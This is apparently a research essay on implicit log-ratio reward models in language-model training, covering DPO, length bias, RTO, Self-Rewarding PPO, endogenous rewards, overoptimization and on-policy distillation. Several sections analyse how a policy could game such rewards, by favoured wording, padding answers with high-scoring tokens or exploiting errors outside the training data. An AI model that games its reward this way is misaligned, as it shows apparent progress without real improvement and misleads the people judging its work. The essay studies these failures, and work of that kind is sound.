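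After training on maths, both kinds of model scored about 97% on RewardMATH. On the other maths benchmark, which Razin and colleagues treat as the same subject in different wording, the explicit model scored 98.8% and the implicit one 51.5%. An implicit model trained on general chat did better on that benchmark than the one trained on maths, scoring 73.7%. A reward tied to RewardMATH's wording would explain this, although the two benchmarks may differ in more than their wording.

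Implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed. Those trained on chat beat their explicit counterparts by 22 points on RewardBench maths and 8 on code, and those trained on maths beat theirs by 14 points on code. Razin and colleagues leave explaining these wins to future work. The maths-trained models of both kinds scored below 50% on the chat tests, so their similar results show only that neither had learned anything useful about chat. Lin and colleagues had found one comparable case, in which an implicit model trained on chatbot conversations scored 73.6% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, against 62.0% for the explicit one. The explicit model was better at reasoning with their other two training datasets.

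### Do implicit models fail because they must also generate?

Another explanation for the accuracy gap is that an implicit reward model would seem to need the ability to write correct answers as well as check them, because it raises their reward by making them more likely. An explicit reward model only needs to check answers, which is often easier than writing them.

Razin and colleagues prove that a log-ratio reward model can rank answers correctly even if it almost never generates a correct one. Multiplying the reference model's probability of each correct answer by exp(δ/β), then rescaling, is enough to rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ. With β = 0.05 and a margin of 0.1, that factor is about 7.4. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the resulting reward model would write one at most about 7.4 times in a billion, but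 it would still rank every pair correctly.

They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit model picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit model 98.0%. Given one attempt to write a route for each training and test network, the implicit model never produced a valid one. A reward model can therefore judge answers well without being able to write them. The implicit model's accuracy on the new networks also fits the token explanation, because every route uses the same ten numbers, so the test contains no unfamiliar tokens.

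Razin and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to test whether two other differences between implicit and explicit reward models explain the gap. An implicit reward depends on representations partway through the answer, which might be misleading, so they trained an explicit model on the average of all those representations. They also trained an implicit model without a reference model. Neither change removed the gap. A third kind of reward model, whose reward is the probability that a language model replies "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct, behaved like the explicit models. When trained on RewardMATH, it scored 91.8% on the maths benchmark, compared with 51.5% for the implicit models. Its reward is also a token probability, but the token is always "Yes", whatever words the answer contains.

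### How whole-answer training divides the credit

These experiments compare rewards for whole answers. Reading an implicit reward token by token has the further problem, noted earlier, that training constrains only the sum of the token rewards.

The loss can't distinguish between two reward models that give an answer the same total score. For a correct answer of four tokens, one model might give scores of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, and another 0, 0, 0 and 1.2. Both totals are 1.2, so both models predict a 77% chance that the answer is correct, and both have a loss of −ln σ(1.2), or about 0.263. After two tokens, though, the first model's running total is 0.6 and the second's is 0. If these running totals are Q values, only the first model's show any progress in the first half of the answer. DPO's loss has the same limitation, since it depends only on the difference between two totals.

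The loss also doesn't favor any token during training. Its derivative with respect to each of the four scores is the same, −(1 − σ(1.2)), or about −0.23, so it pushes all four up equally. How far each score moves depends on the network and the rest of the data. Training repeatedly pushes up the score of a word that appears in many correct answers and few wrong ones, while the pushes on a word equally common in both largely cancel. A phrase that is typical of correct answers can therefore get credit even if it did nothing to make them correct.

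The cap on ratios from the previous section limits how much positive credit a single token can get. With β = 1, a token scores 1.2 when π_φ gives it 3.3 times its reference probability. With β = 0.05, the same score requires a ratio of about 26 billion, which is possible only for a token that the reference model almost never writes. A small β therefore forces the reward for common words to spread over many tokens, but it doesn't ensure that each token gets the right share.

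Gao and colleagues argue that reward models trained on whole answers may rank familiar answers well but locate errors unreliably when the format changes. They propose training the reward model on partial answers as well.

Some evidence suggests that the split stays unsettled for much of training. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked token rewards over a DPO run. The overall ranking of tokens by size of reward came to resemble the final one, but the top 20% at earlier checkpoints overlapped only partly with the top 20% at the end. In a separate run with the paper's own method, which learns how much credit each token should get, the early and final top fifths overlapped by 33.6%, compared with an average of 20% for two random fifths. Two checkpoints of the same reward model can therefore single out largely different tokens. This doesn't show that the final division is wrong, since the reward model could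 be getting better at assigning credit.

As the previous section showed, misplaced credit matters under discounting, clipping or some kinds of normalization. Rewards tied to wording are a problem even without these, because they make the total reward wrong.

### What a policy could exploit

A policy could gain reward from a frozen reward model of this kind by rephrasing its answers. If two proofs are equally sound but one uses wording that was common in the preferred training answers, that proof is likely to score higher.

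A policy could also earn more by switching to a wrong answer that is worded differently. In the agreement experiment, a policy that usually wrote "My response would be certainly" would nearly always have earned more by writing "I lean toward nope". A policy free to use any wording might instead find "A truthful reply is yes", which expresses agreement and probably earns more than either. Which wording a policy would learn depends on what it already tends to write, and Razin and colleagues did not train a policy to test this. They also left rewards for parts of an answer to future work.

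Lin and colleagues trained policies with both explicit and implicit rewards, using repeated rounds of DPO rather than reinforcement learning on token scores. They first trained a 2-billion-parameter model with DPO. In each later round, the policy generated eight answers to every prompt, a frozen reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained the policy on that pair. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 10.1% after the first round. Two rounds later, it was 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one. A less accurate reward model could explain the smaller gain with the implicit reward, even if the policy exploited nothing.

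## Does a log-ratio reward favour longer answers?

A log-ratio reward favours longer answers when the extra tokens' scores are positive on average, and shorter answers when they are negative on average. The sign depends on which model wrote the text and on the data used to train the reward model. The training algorithm can also add a length incentive when it subtracts a baseline. These effects follow from arithmetic, but nearly all the measured answer lengths come from policies trained with DPO rather than by reinforcement learning on token scores.

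### When extra tokens pay

The implicit reward of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so its size tends to grow with length. In an earlier example, an implicit PRM gave a 500-token answer a total reward of 2.2. Adding 100 tokens with the same average score would raise the total to about 2.6 and the predicted chance of correctness from 90% to 93%, even if those tokens only restated the solution. If the average score were negative, the same padding would lower the total.

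A reward model doesn't have to favour longer answers. When padding doesn't affect whether an answer is correct, an ideal implicit PRM would give the padding a total score of zero. But a real PRM's training data may contain little padding of the kind that a policy later produces.

The average score also depends on which model wrote the text, being positive for π_φ and negative for the reference model. In the earlier example with tokens A, B and C, the average log ratio was 0.034 for a policy that copied π_φ. For a policy that copied the reference model, it is −0.026. Over 100 such positions, with β = 0.05, the first policy gains 0.17 in reward and the second loses 0.13. A policy that starts as a copy of the reference model therefore gets more reward for shorter answers at first. Once it has moved far enough toward π_φ, or past it, longer answers increase its reward.

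The policy stops by writing an end-of-text token, which also receives a log-ratio reward. The incentive to continue is the expected return from continuing minus the reward for that token. A discount factor of zero removes this comparison.

### Does the bias come from the data?

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that people's preference for longer answers was too small to account for the lengths they measured, contrary to the common explanation that models write long answers because the reward model learns this preference. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on two sets of human preferences, one of chatbot conversations and one of summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for conversations and 37.9 against 35.2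 for summaries, but the trained models wrote answers about twice as long, on average, as those in the data. Models trained with a smaller β, which lets a model move further from the reference, wrote longer answers still.

Park and colleagues then used the trained models as reward models to score the answers in the preference data and new answers written by the DPO policy. For each group, they fitted a straight line predicting reward from length. On the preference data, length and reward had little or no correlation. On the policy's answers, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in reward (a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.68). Park and colleagues conclude that the policy exploits errors the reward model makes outside its training data.

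Summing the token scores could also explain why reward rises with length. π_φ, the model in the numerator of the ratio, also wrote the new answers, and text drawn from it has a positive average score. Its total reward would therefore tend to rise with length even if the reward model had learned nothing about length. Because the regression used total rewards, it can't separate this effect from a learned preference for long answers. Under either explanation, a policy approaching π_φ will be able to increase its reward by writing longer answers.

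Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, found a similar bias in their method, DICE. They took a model already trained with DPO, had it write 16 answers to each prompt, and used its own implicit reward to pick the best and the worst. The best answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the worst. Chen and colleagues suggest that the cause is annotators' preference for verbose answers, but they also show that the preferred and rejected answers in the original training data had almost the same average length. This makes summing the log-ratio over tokens a more likely cause than the training data. Picking the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers also turns a modest correlation between reward and length into a larger gap in length.

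The biased reward was still informative. On 500 pairs of the model's own answers, it matched GPT-4o's preference 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same data. Some of that agreement may reflect length, since Park and colleagues note that GPT-4 favors longer answers when judging.

### How DPO's loss can teach length

In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trace part of the bias to DPO's training loss. The loss depends on the difference between two sums:

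Δ = Σ (token scores of y⁺) − Σ (token scores of y⁻)

The two answers usually differ in length, so the sums have different numbers of terms. Suppose training raises every token score by 0.01. If the preferred answer has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 80, Δ rises by 0.2 and the loss falls, although the model has learned nothing about what makes an answer good. If the preferred answer is the shorter one, lowering every score reduces the loss. Training can raise the scores of the tokens that typical answers contain, though it can't raise the score of every possible token.

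To test the effect of length, Lu and colleagues took two subsets of 27,000 pairs each from UltraFeedback, the collection of chat answers used in the paraphrasing experiments. The preferred answer was always the longer one in the first subset and always the shorter one in the second. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on each subset and on the full data, using both DPO and their own method, SamPO. SamPO randomly samples as many tokens from each answer as the shorter one contains, so both sums have the same number of terms and raising every score by the same amount leaves Δ unchanged.

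The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. The starting model scored 49.7%.

| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Preferred answer shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All | 52.0 | 52.8 |

When the preferred answers were shorter, DPO reduced accuracy at following precise instructions to 6.0%, from 37.2% before training. SamPO avoided most of this drop using the same pairs, so the data alone can't explain it. A general fall in token scores would explain it, because the model would become less likely to write ordinary answers at all, but Lu and colleagues didn't test that mechanism directly.

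Their account of the training updates is less convincing. They argue that pairs with a longer preferred answer contribute more to training because Δ is too large. The update does include more tokens from the preferred answer, but DPO also multiplies it by σ(−Δ), which shrinks as Δ grows, so these pairs could contribute either more or less overall.

### Correcting for length

Park and colleagues instead add α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|) to Δ during training, where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer and α sets the strength of the correction. This term accounts for the part of people's preference that comes from length, so the log ratio doesn't have to. Chen and colleagues leave the loss alone and change the scores with which they pick answers:

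r_LR(y) = r(y) − α|y|

Here |y| is the number of characters, and α is chosen to bring the average length difference between the best and worst answers as close to zero as possible. With α = 0.023, the difference fell from 1,031 characters to −21.

The next table gives the average answer lengths of trained policies. Chen and colleagues trained theirs for one round, either on newly written answers alone or on an equal mix of these and the original preference data.

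| Policy and test | Start | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, Tulu2-13B, AlpacaEval | 262 tokens | 372 tokens | 339 tokens |
| Lu and colleagues, Llama3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval | 421 tokens | 422 tokens | 375 tokens |
| Lu and colleagues, Pythia-2.8B, conversations | not given | 250 tokens | 113 tokens |
| Lu and colleagues, Pythia-2.8B, summaries | not given | 54 tokens | 70 tokens |
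| Chen and colleagues, Zephyr-7B, AlpacaEval, new answers | not given | 2,570 characters | 2,109 characters |
| Chen and colleagues, Zephyr-7B, AlpacaEval, mixed data | not given | 2,600 characters | 1,848 characters |

Answers don't always grow longer. DPO left the Llama model's answers at their original length, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the model's extensive earlier training. SamPO's summaries were longer than DPO's, although GPT-4 also preferred them more often.

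Park and colleagues' run on conversations gives better evidence that some of the extra length was exploitation. Answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data). Their win rate, the rate at which GPT-4 preferred them to the original answers, peaked at that point, while length kept rising for the rest of training. The run with the length correction finished with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long.

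Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With mixed data, leaving out the penalty raised the raw win rate on AlpacaEval from 17.7% to 19.1% but lowered the length-adjusted win rate from 19.0% to 15.9%. The policy trained without the penalty had gained partly from the judge's preference for long answers. A penalty can also be too strong, since doubling α cut answers to 1,185 characters and the length-adjusted win rate to 14.9%.

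Dividing the total reward by the number of tokens removes the direct incentive for length, but any token that scores below the average so far then lowers the reward, however useful it is to the reader. If four tokens score 0.05, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.01, their average is 0.03, and stopping after two would raise it to 0.05. Lu and colleagues saw very short answers from SimPO, a DPO variant that uses the average log probability per token and no reference model. Its conversational answers averaged 15 tokens, and one was just "Sure!" where the preferred answer in the data offered to provide some links.

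### Subtracting a baseline from every token

A penalty of α per token is the same as subtracting α from every token's score. Some reinforcement learning algorithms do this without intending to penalize length, because they subtract their baseline from each token before adding up the returns. If R_t is the ordinary return from token t in an answer of T tokens, and b is the baseline, the return becomes

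R_t − b(T − t + 1)

The policy controls how many tokens remain, so this baseline, unlike an ordinary one, can change the average update.

Suppose the other answers to a prompt each have six tokens, and each token has a reward of 0.01. Their average reward is then 0.06 per answer and 0.01 per token. The table gives the undiscounted return at the first token for four possible answers.

| Score per token | Tokens | No baseline | 0.06 subtracted once | 0.01 subtracted per token | 0.06 subtracted per token |
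|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.16 |
| 0.02 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.32 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.22 |
| 0.005 | 8 | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.44 |

All the scores are positive, so adding four tokens increases the return of both kinds of answer if there is no baseline or if the baseline is subtracted only once per answer. If 0.01 is subtracted for each token instead, extra length raises the return of the answer whose tokens score higher than its peers' and lowers the return of the other.

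This per-token baseline also corrects the simplest form of length bias. If the reward model raises every token's score by the same amount, the baseline rises equally and the returns stay the same. A padding token that scores 0.005 now lowers the return by 0.005 instead of raising it. If correct answers tend to have higher token scores, the reward still favours lengthening them and shortening wrong ones. It also favours repeating any phrase whose score stays above the baseline, whether or not the phrase improves the answer.

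PRIME subtracts its baseline token by token, but its published formula leaves the size of the baseline unclear. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, give the implicit part of the advantage as

Σ_{s≥t} γ^(s−t) · [ r_φ(y_s) − (1/(K−1)) Σ_{j≠i} r_φ(y^j) ]

where γ is the discount factor, K is the number of rollouts per prompt, and i is the rollout in question. By the paper's own definition, r_φ(y^j) is the reward of a whole answer. Read literally, the formula subtracts the peers' average total from every token, as in the table's last column. If the peers' average total were 2.2, a typical 500-token answer would get an implicit return of about −1,100, against an outcome reward of at most 1. Every extra token would cost about 2.2, or earn a similar amount if the peers' average total were −2.2.

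The accompanying text suggests a per-token average instead, since it describes the baseline as coming from "averaged implicit process rewards". In the paper's first release, Cui and colleagues also give a version for GRPO (another reinforcement learning algorithm) that explicitly divides each answer's reward by its length. The September 2025 revision keeps both the ambiguous formula and the "averaged" wording.

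Even with the smaller baseline, the incentive to write longer answers is sizable. With β = 0.05, an answer whose tokens have probability ratios about 4% higher than its peers' tokens gains roughly 0.002 per token. Over 500 tokens, that adds up to about 1, the same as the reward for a correct answer. Another 100 such tokens add 0.2, so they raise the expected total reward unless they lower the chance of a correct answer by more than about 20 percentage points.

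The GRPO version also divides by the standard deviation of the answers' per-token averages. An answer one standard deviation above the mean would get 1 per token, or 500 over 500 tokens, while the outcome part of the advantage is usually around 1 or 2. The version for REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm, has no baseline, so its length incentive comes only from the sum.

### Answer lengths under reinforcement learning

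These variants of PRIME should affect length differently, but in their main text Cui and colleagues report rewards, accuracy and computing time, not answer lengths. Yang and colleagues recorded lengths in their distillation runs, where the reward came from a fixed teacher.

PRIME's timings give indirect evidence about answer length. Generating rollouts took 281.7 seconds per training step with PRIME and 282.4 seconds with the outcome reward alone. Updating the policy took 156.6 and 157.9 seconds, respectively. Both operations take longer when answers are longer, so the implicit reward probably caused no large change in average length over the steps that Cui and colleagues timed. Correct answers could still have grown longer while wrong ones grew shorter, which a per-token baseline would encourage, without changing the average.

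## What have policies learned from frozen log-ratio rewards?

In three projects published in 2024 and 2025, researchers used reinforcement learning to train policies on rewards computed from frozen language models, and the policies improved on most independent tests. In one project, a policy exploited its reward. When each token was rewarded with its own log ratio, the answers kept getting longer and worse. But the runs were short, and the researchers mostly reported benchmark scores, which reveal little about the words a policy came to prefer.

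### Two log ratios and their settings

In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) proposed Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). They start from a model fine-tuned on example answers, train a copy of it further with DPO, and reward the policy at every token with the log ratio of the DPO model's probability to the fine-tuned model's. The policy starts as the fine-tuned model, the denominator of this ratio.

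Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, used no preference data. The numerator of their log-ratio reward is a model fine-tuned on example answers, and the denominator is the pretrained model it came from. The policy again starts as the fine-tuned model, but here that model is the numerator. Neither project used correctness labels, whereas PRIME's own run with a frozen reward model did.

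| Run | Reward weight β | KL penalty α | Other reward | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTO, chat (Llama-3-8B) | 0.05 | 0.01 | Explicit reward model, weight 1 | 1 epoch |
| RTO, summaries (Pythia-2.8B) | 0.1 | 0.05 | None listed | 1 epoch, about 240 iterations |
| Self-Rewarding PPO (Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B) | 1 | 0.2 or 0.5 | None | 2 or 3 episodes |

In every run β is at least twice α, so the policy that maximizes the log-ratio part of the objective lies well beyond π_φ, as in the earlier example with tokens A, B and C. Zhang and colleagues don't say which model they measure the KL penalty from. PPO software usually measures it from the policy's starting point, which would move the optimum even further beyond π_φ. With α = 0.5, the optimum would then be the same as for β/α = 3 in RTO's arrangement.

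The policies probably stopped well short of these optima. Zhang and colleagues clipped updates at 20% and used a policy learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, a tenth of the rate in RTO's chat run. Zhong and colleagues stopped after one epoch because further training brought little gain, and they don't describe any decline after that point.

### Answers that kept growing

Zhang and colleagues used the log ratio as the reward for each token and found that the policy's answers grew longer, unnaturally wordy and worse. Almost every token scored zero or more, whatever it contributed to the answer, and the end-of-text token had no distinctive score. The policy could therefore increase its total reward by writing more.

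The calculation in the previous section predicts this outcome. This policy started as π_φ, so longer answers received more reward from the first batch. RTO's policy started as the reference model, so its log-ratio reward initially favoured shorter answers.

Zhang and colleagues fixed the problem by adding up the token scores and giving the total as a single reward at the end-of-text token. They say this removed the policy's incentive to write excessively long answers. But the rewards still add up to the same total, so with full, undiscounted returns, the policy's average incentive doesn't change.

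The difference more likely comes from how PPO estimates advantages. PPO trains a critic, a second network that predicts the return from an unfinished answer. At each token, PPO adds the reward received to the change in the critic's prediction. A token's advantage is the sum of these values for that token and all later ones, with each later value multiplied by 0.95 for every token of distance. Only 0.6% of a reward given 100 tokens later reaches the token directly, and the rest must come through the critic's predictions. The two versions would still agree on average if the critic were perfect, but while it is still learning, a reward at the end gives early tokens a much weaker signal. The fix may therefore have slowed the exploitation without removing the incentive.

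Results on AlpacaEval suggest that answers still got longer after the fix. The table gives win rates in percent before and after reinforcement learning on the whole-answer reward. For the last two rows, the fine-tuning data also included GPT-4's answers to 9,000 prompts from the collection used for reinforcement learning.

| Model | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 9.0 → 12.5 | 4.6 → 13.2 |
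| Llama-3-8B | 9.5 → 11.9 | 5.0 → 8.0 |
| Mistral-7B, extra data | 22.6 → 21.7 | 16.2 → 21.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, extra data | 19.7 → 19.2 | 14.3 → 23.5 |

In the first two rows, the policy improved even after the adjustment for length. In the last two, the raw win rate rose by 5 and 9 points while the length-adjusted rate fell slightly, which is consistent with answers growing longer without getting better.

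The last two runs still weren't failures. The Llama policy's accuracy rose from 31.5% to 45.4% at following precise instructions and from 47.3% to 53.2% on grade-school maths problems. The starting models' raw win rates were below their adjusted ones, which suggests that their answers were rather short, so some extra length may have helped readers.

### What Reinforced Token Optimization gained from token scores

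Unlike Self-Rewarding PPO, RTO's chat run used a one-billion-parameter explicit reward model to score each finished answer. Zhong and colleagues say this helps to stop answers from becoming extremely long or short. They also recommend a small β so that the log ratio doesn't dominate. They don't show what the chat policy writes without the explicit reward.

They varied how the log ratio entered the reward. The table gives percentage scores on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The fine-tuned starting model scored 13.2, 8.6 and 9.2.

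| Reward | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard, style-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward only (ordinary PPO) | 19.5 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| RTO | 27.0 | 22.5 | 20.3 |
| RTO, all rewards paid at the end | 21.1 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| RTO, total log ratio subtracted at the end | 27.5 | 21.7 | 19.2 |

In the last row, the policy still receives a log-ratio score at each token, but the sum of those scores is subtracted at the final token. The answer's total reward is then just the explicit reward, apart from the KL penalty, and padding with high-scoring tokens adds no log-ratio reward overall. This version did about as well as RTO. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the token scores help mainly as reward shaping, by giving the policy earlier feedback. The chat run is therefore weak evidence that a policy can safely maximize a frozen log-ratio total, since the policy improved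 about as much when that total was zero.

The earlier feedback can speed up learning considerably. RTO matched ordinary PPO with about an eighth of the data. Zhong and colleagues also prove bounds on the number of tries needed in an idealized case with A possible tokens and answers of H tokens, where the reward is the log probability under some strong model. A learner that sees only the total reward for each answer must try all A^H answers to be sure of finding the best one, while a learner that sees token scores can abandon an opening as soon as its probability falls below a known minimum for the best answer. If that minimum is A^−ξ, the learner with token scores needs at most A^(ξ+1) tries. With two tokens, three positions and a minimum of one half, that is 4 tries instead of 8.

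This proof holds whether or not high-scoring answers are good, so token scores should also help a policy find a flaw in the reward faster. This may be another reason Zhang and colleagues saw runaway length only with token-level rewards.

The theoretical version of RTO subtracts a penalty from each token's score. The penalty grows as the token and its context become less like those in the preference data, so rare tokens would often receive a large one. The guarantee that the algorithm finds a near-optimal policy relies on this penalty, but the practical version omits it and uses the DPO model's log ratios unchanged.

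The summarization run tests the log ratio more cleanly, since its settings list no explicit reward. GPT-4 preferred RTO's summaries to the DPO model's in 61% of 100 comparisons, and to the fine-tuned model's in 67%. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the 61% only just excludes a tie.

By the end of this run, the policy's average implicit reward was about 0.4. Since β was 0.1, the average log ratio was about 4. That average equals KL(π, π_ref) − KL(π, π_φ), so the policy's KL divergence from the reference model was at least 4. Zhong and colleagues don't report the DPO model's average reward on its own summaries, which is needed to tell whether the policy had also gone past π_φ. When they gave the same reward only at the end of each summary, the average stayed at about −0.2, and GPT-4 preferred the results to the fine-tuned model's summaries only 51% of the time.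 That policy may not have moved far from the reference model.

### A reward from a single frozen model

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, took their reward from one frozen model and called it the endogenous reward. It builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. Li and colleagues show that ordinary next-token training makes a model's logits a valid Q-function for one version of this problem. Subtracting the value of the text after a token from the token's Q value gives its reward:

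r(y_t) = τ log π̂(y_t | y_<t) + V(y_<t) − V(y_≤t)

Here π̂ is the frozen model, τ is a scale factor, and V is the value of the text so far, computed from the logits. The V terms are potential-based shaping, so when the rewards are summed over a whole answer, they cancel except for one that depends only on the prompt. The rest of the sum is τ log π̂(y), which is highest for the answer with the highest probability under the frozen model.

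The endogenous reward resembles a log ratio whose denominator gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, but it omits the constant that such a denominator would add per token. A log ratio between two trained models can be highest for tokens to which the reference model assigns low probability, whereas the endogenous reward is highest for predictable tokens. A token's log probability is never above zero, so extra text can't raise the total, but a stock phrase that the model predicts with near certainty barely lowers it.

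Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open maths model, as both the starting policy and the frozen reward model. They trained on competition problems with answers of up to 1,024 tokens and a KL penalty of 0.01. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. If the penalty was measured from the starting model and τ was 1, the optimal policy is proportional to π̂^101, so an answer 10% more probable than another would become about 15,000 times as probable.

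The policy may therefore have improved mainly by sampling less randomly. The one before-and-after example that Li and colleagues describe fits this explanation. The starting model drifted into nonsense and then Python code, while the trained policy wrote a short, clear solution. Comparing the trained policy with the starting model's most probable answers would help show whether the policy had learned anything more.

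Li and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning on this reward improves a bound on how far the policy falls short of an expert, from quadratic to linear in answer length. But the bound is proportional to the model's largest error in log probability for any token in any context, so a single badly estimated rare token can make it useless. The derivation also assumes that the training text comes from near-optimal experts, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out, and ordinary web text hardly meets that standard.

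Li and colleagues argue that extracting a new endogenous reward from the improved policy and training again would change nothing, because the policy is already optimal for that reward. PRIME's updates differ because they use fresh correctness labels. Li and colleagues also warn that their reward could amplify a model's existing biases, including false beliefs, and suggest periodic corrections from people or rules.

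### Too much optimization on fixed pairs

DPO can itself produce a policy that gets worse as it moves away from the reference model. The standard description of this pattern comes from explicit reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labelled the data for a second reward model, and they tracked the gold score while policies optimized the second model's score. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

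R(d) = d (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, and a and b are fitted constants. With b above zero, the curve rises to a peak and then falls, returning to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar curve for DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. All three train on fixed pairs of answers, without rollouts or a separate policy that maximizes a frozen log ratio. The results therefore don't show what happens in reinforcement learning on token scores, but they do concern the kind of model that supplies the numerator in RTO.

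Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell. Runs with weak KL constraints often peaked after training on a quarter of the data. The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. The 2022 formula and a quadratic in d both fitted these win rates well, so the rise and fall are better established than the exact curve.

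Length explains only part of the decline. Adding Park and colleagues' length correction changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not prevent the eventual decline. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs was almost unrelated to the quality of the policy's summaries. High accuracy on prepared answers, which static tests of reward models measure, therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy.

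Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers missing from the data. The DPO loss depends only on the answers in each pair, so it doesn't determine how probable the others become. In their example with three possible answers, one person prefers the first to the second and another prefers the reverse. If the reference model gives each answer a probability of one third, the loss is lowest whenever the first two are equally probable. A model that gives each of them 50% achieves this, but so does one that gives them 1% each and the third answer, which appears in no comparison, 98%.

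A frozen reward built from the second model would pass the mistake on to a policy trained with it. The third answer's log ratio is 1.08 and the others' are −3.51, so the policy would receive 4.6β more reward for the third answer, which nobody had judged.

Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small network on an artificial task with three choices at each step and a single preference pair. All three methods made the sequences in the pair less probable and moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. The experiment shows that this shift can happen but doesn't measure how often it does in large language models. A drop in the probability of preferred answers isn't always a bad sign, since win rates in the summarization runs at first rose as that probability fell.

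### Do the failures of explicit reward models carry over?

An explicit reward model can in principle give a high score to any text, so a policy might exploit it by writing nothing, by stringing favoured words together incoherently, or by solving an easier problem than the one given. A log-ratio reward treats these cases differently, so a failure seen with an explicit reward model may not occur with a log ratio. The differences below are derived from the formula and have not been observed in trained policies.

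An empty answer consists of the end-of-text token alone. If the reference model gives that token a probability of one in a million at the start of an answer, the token's score can't exceed 13.8β, or 0.69 when β is 0.05. If π_φ is no more likely than the reference model to stop there, the score is zero or less. Even an empty answer that scores zero would score higher than a typical longer answer if the policy's other tokens have negative scores on average.

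Predictable text receives little reward per token. After several repetitions of a phrase, both models may assign the next repetition a probability close to 1, and a token with a reference probability of 0.99 can score at most 0.01β. The same limit applies to routine steps in solving an easy substitute problem. Small positive scores can still add up over a long answer, as they apparently did when Zhang and colleagues applied their reward token by token.

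Incoherent text has no such tight limit, because the reference model gives most of its tokens a low probability. The two models may also have had little training on similar text, so large differences between them could be accidental. A policy could earn a high reward by exploiting such a difference, especially if the KL penalty is weak. Zhang and colleagues noticed the growth in length, but neither they nor Zhong and colleagues report counts of rare tokens, repeated passages or stock phrases in their policies' answers.

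## What happens when the reward compares a fixed teacher with the policy?

A policy trained with a reward that compares it with a fixed teacher often comes close to the teacher's accuracy. But in some pairs of models, the policy learns to write long, repetitive answers that the teacher almost never writes. One group reported this in 2023 and several more did in 2026, all in policies they had trained. Some of these groups prevented or reversed the failure without retraining the teacher.

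### On-policy distillation as a reward

In on-policy distillation, the policy is the student, and a second model, the teacher, scores its answers. Each token earns

r_t = log π_T(y_t | y_<t) − log π(y_t | y_<t)

where π_T is the teacher and π is the student as it currently stands. The teacher reads the student's finished text once and returns the probability it would have given each token. It writes nothing itself, and the method needs no outcome verifier.

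As derived earlier, the average of this reward over whole answers is −KL(π, π_T), so the student maximizes it only by matching the teacher. Distillation papers call KL(π, π_T) the reverse KL divergence. Unlike PRIME, which retrains the numerator, on-policy distillation keeps the numerator frozen while the denominator changes with the student. It therefore tests whether a changing denominator is enough to prevent exploitation.

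### The claim that nobody can game it

*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that this reward is "unhackable" because low divergence always means a high probability of behaviour that is desirable by the teacher's standard.

The qualification about the teacher matters because a student can match a bad teacher perfectly. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) warns that a teacher that can't do a task passes on its own mistakes. He advises keeping the problems that the teacher usually solves and the student usually doesn't.

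With a good teacher, the method can work very well. Thinking Machines Lab raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a set of competition maths problems from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. The company estimates that reaching 70% by further supervised training would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation. But the model had already trained on 400,000 worked solutions from another reasoning model, so it probably wrote fairly normal solutions from the start.

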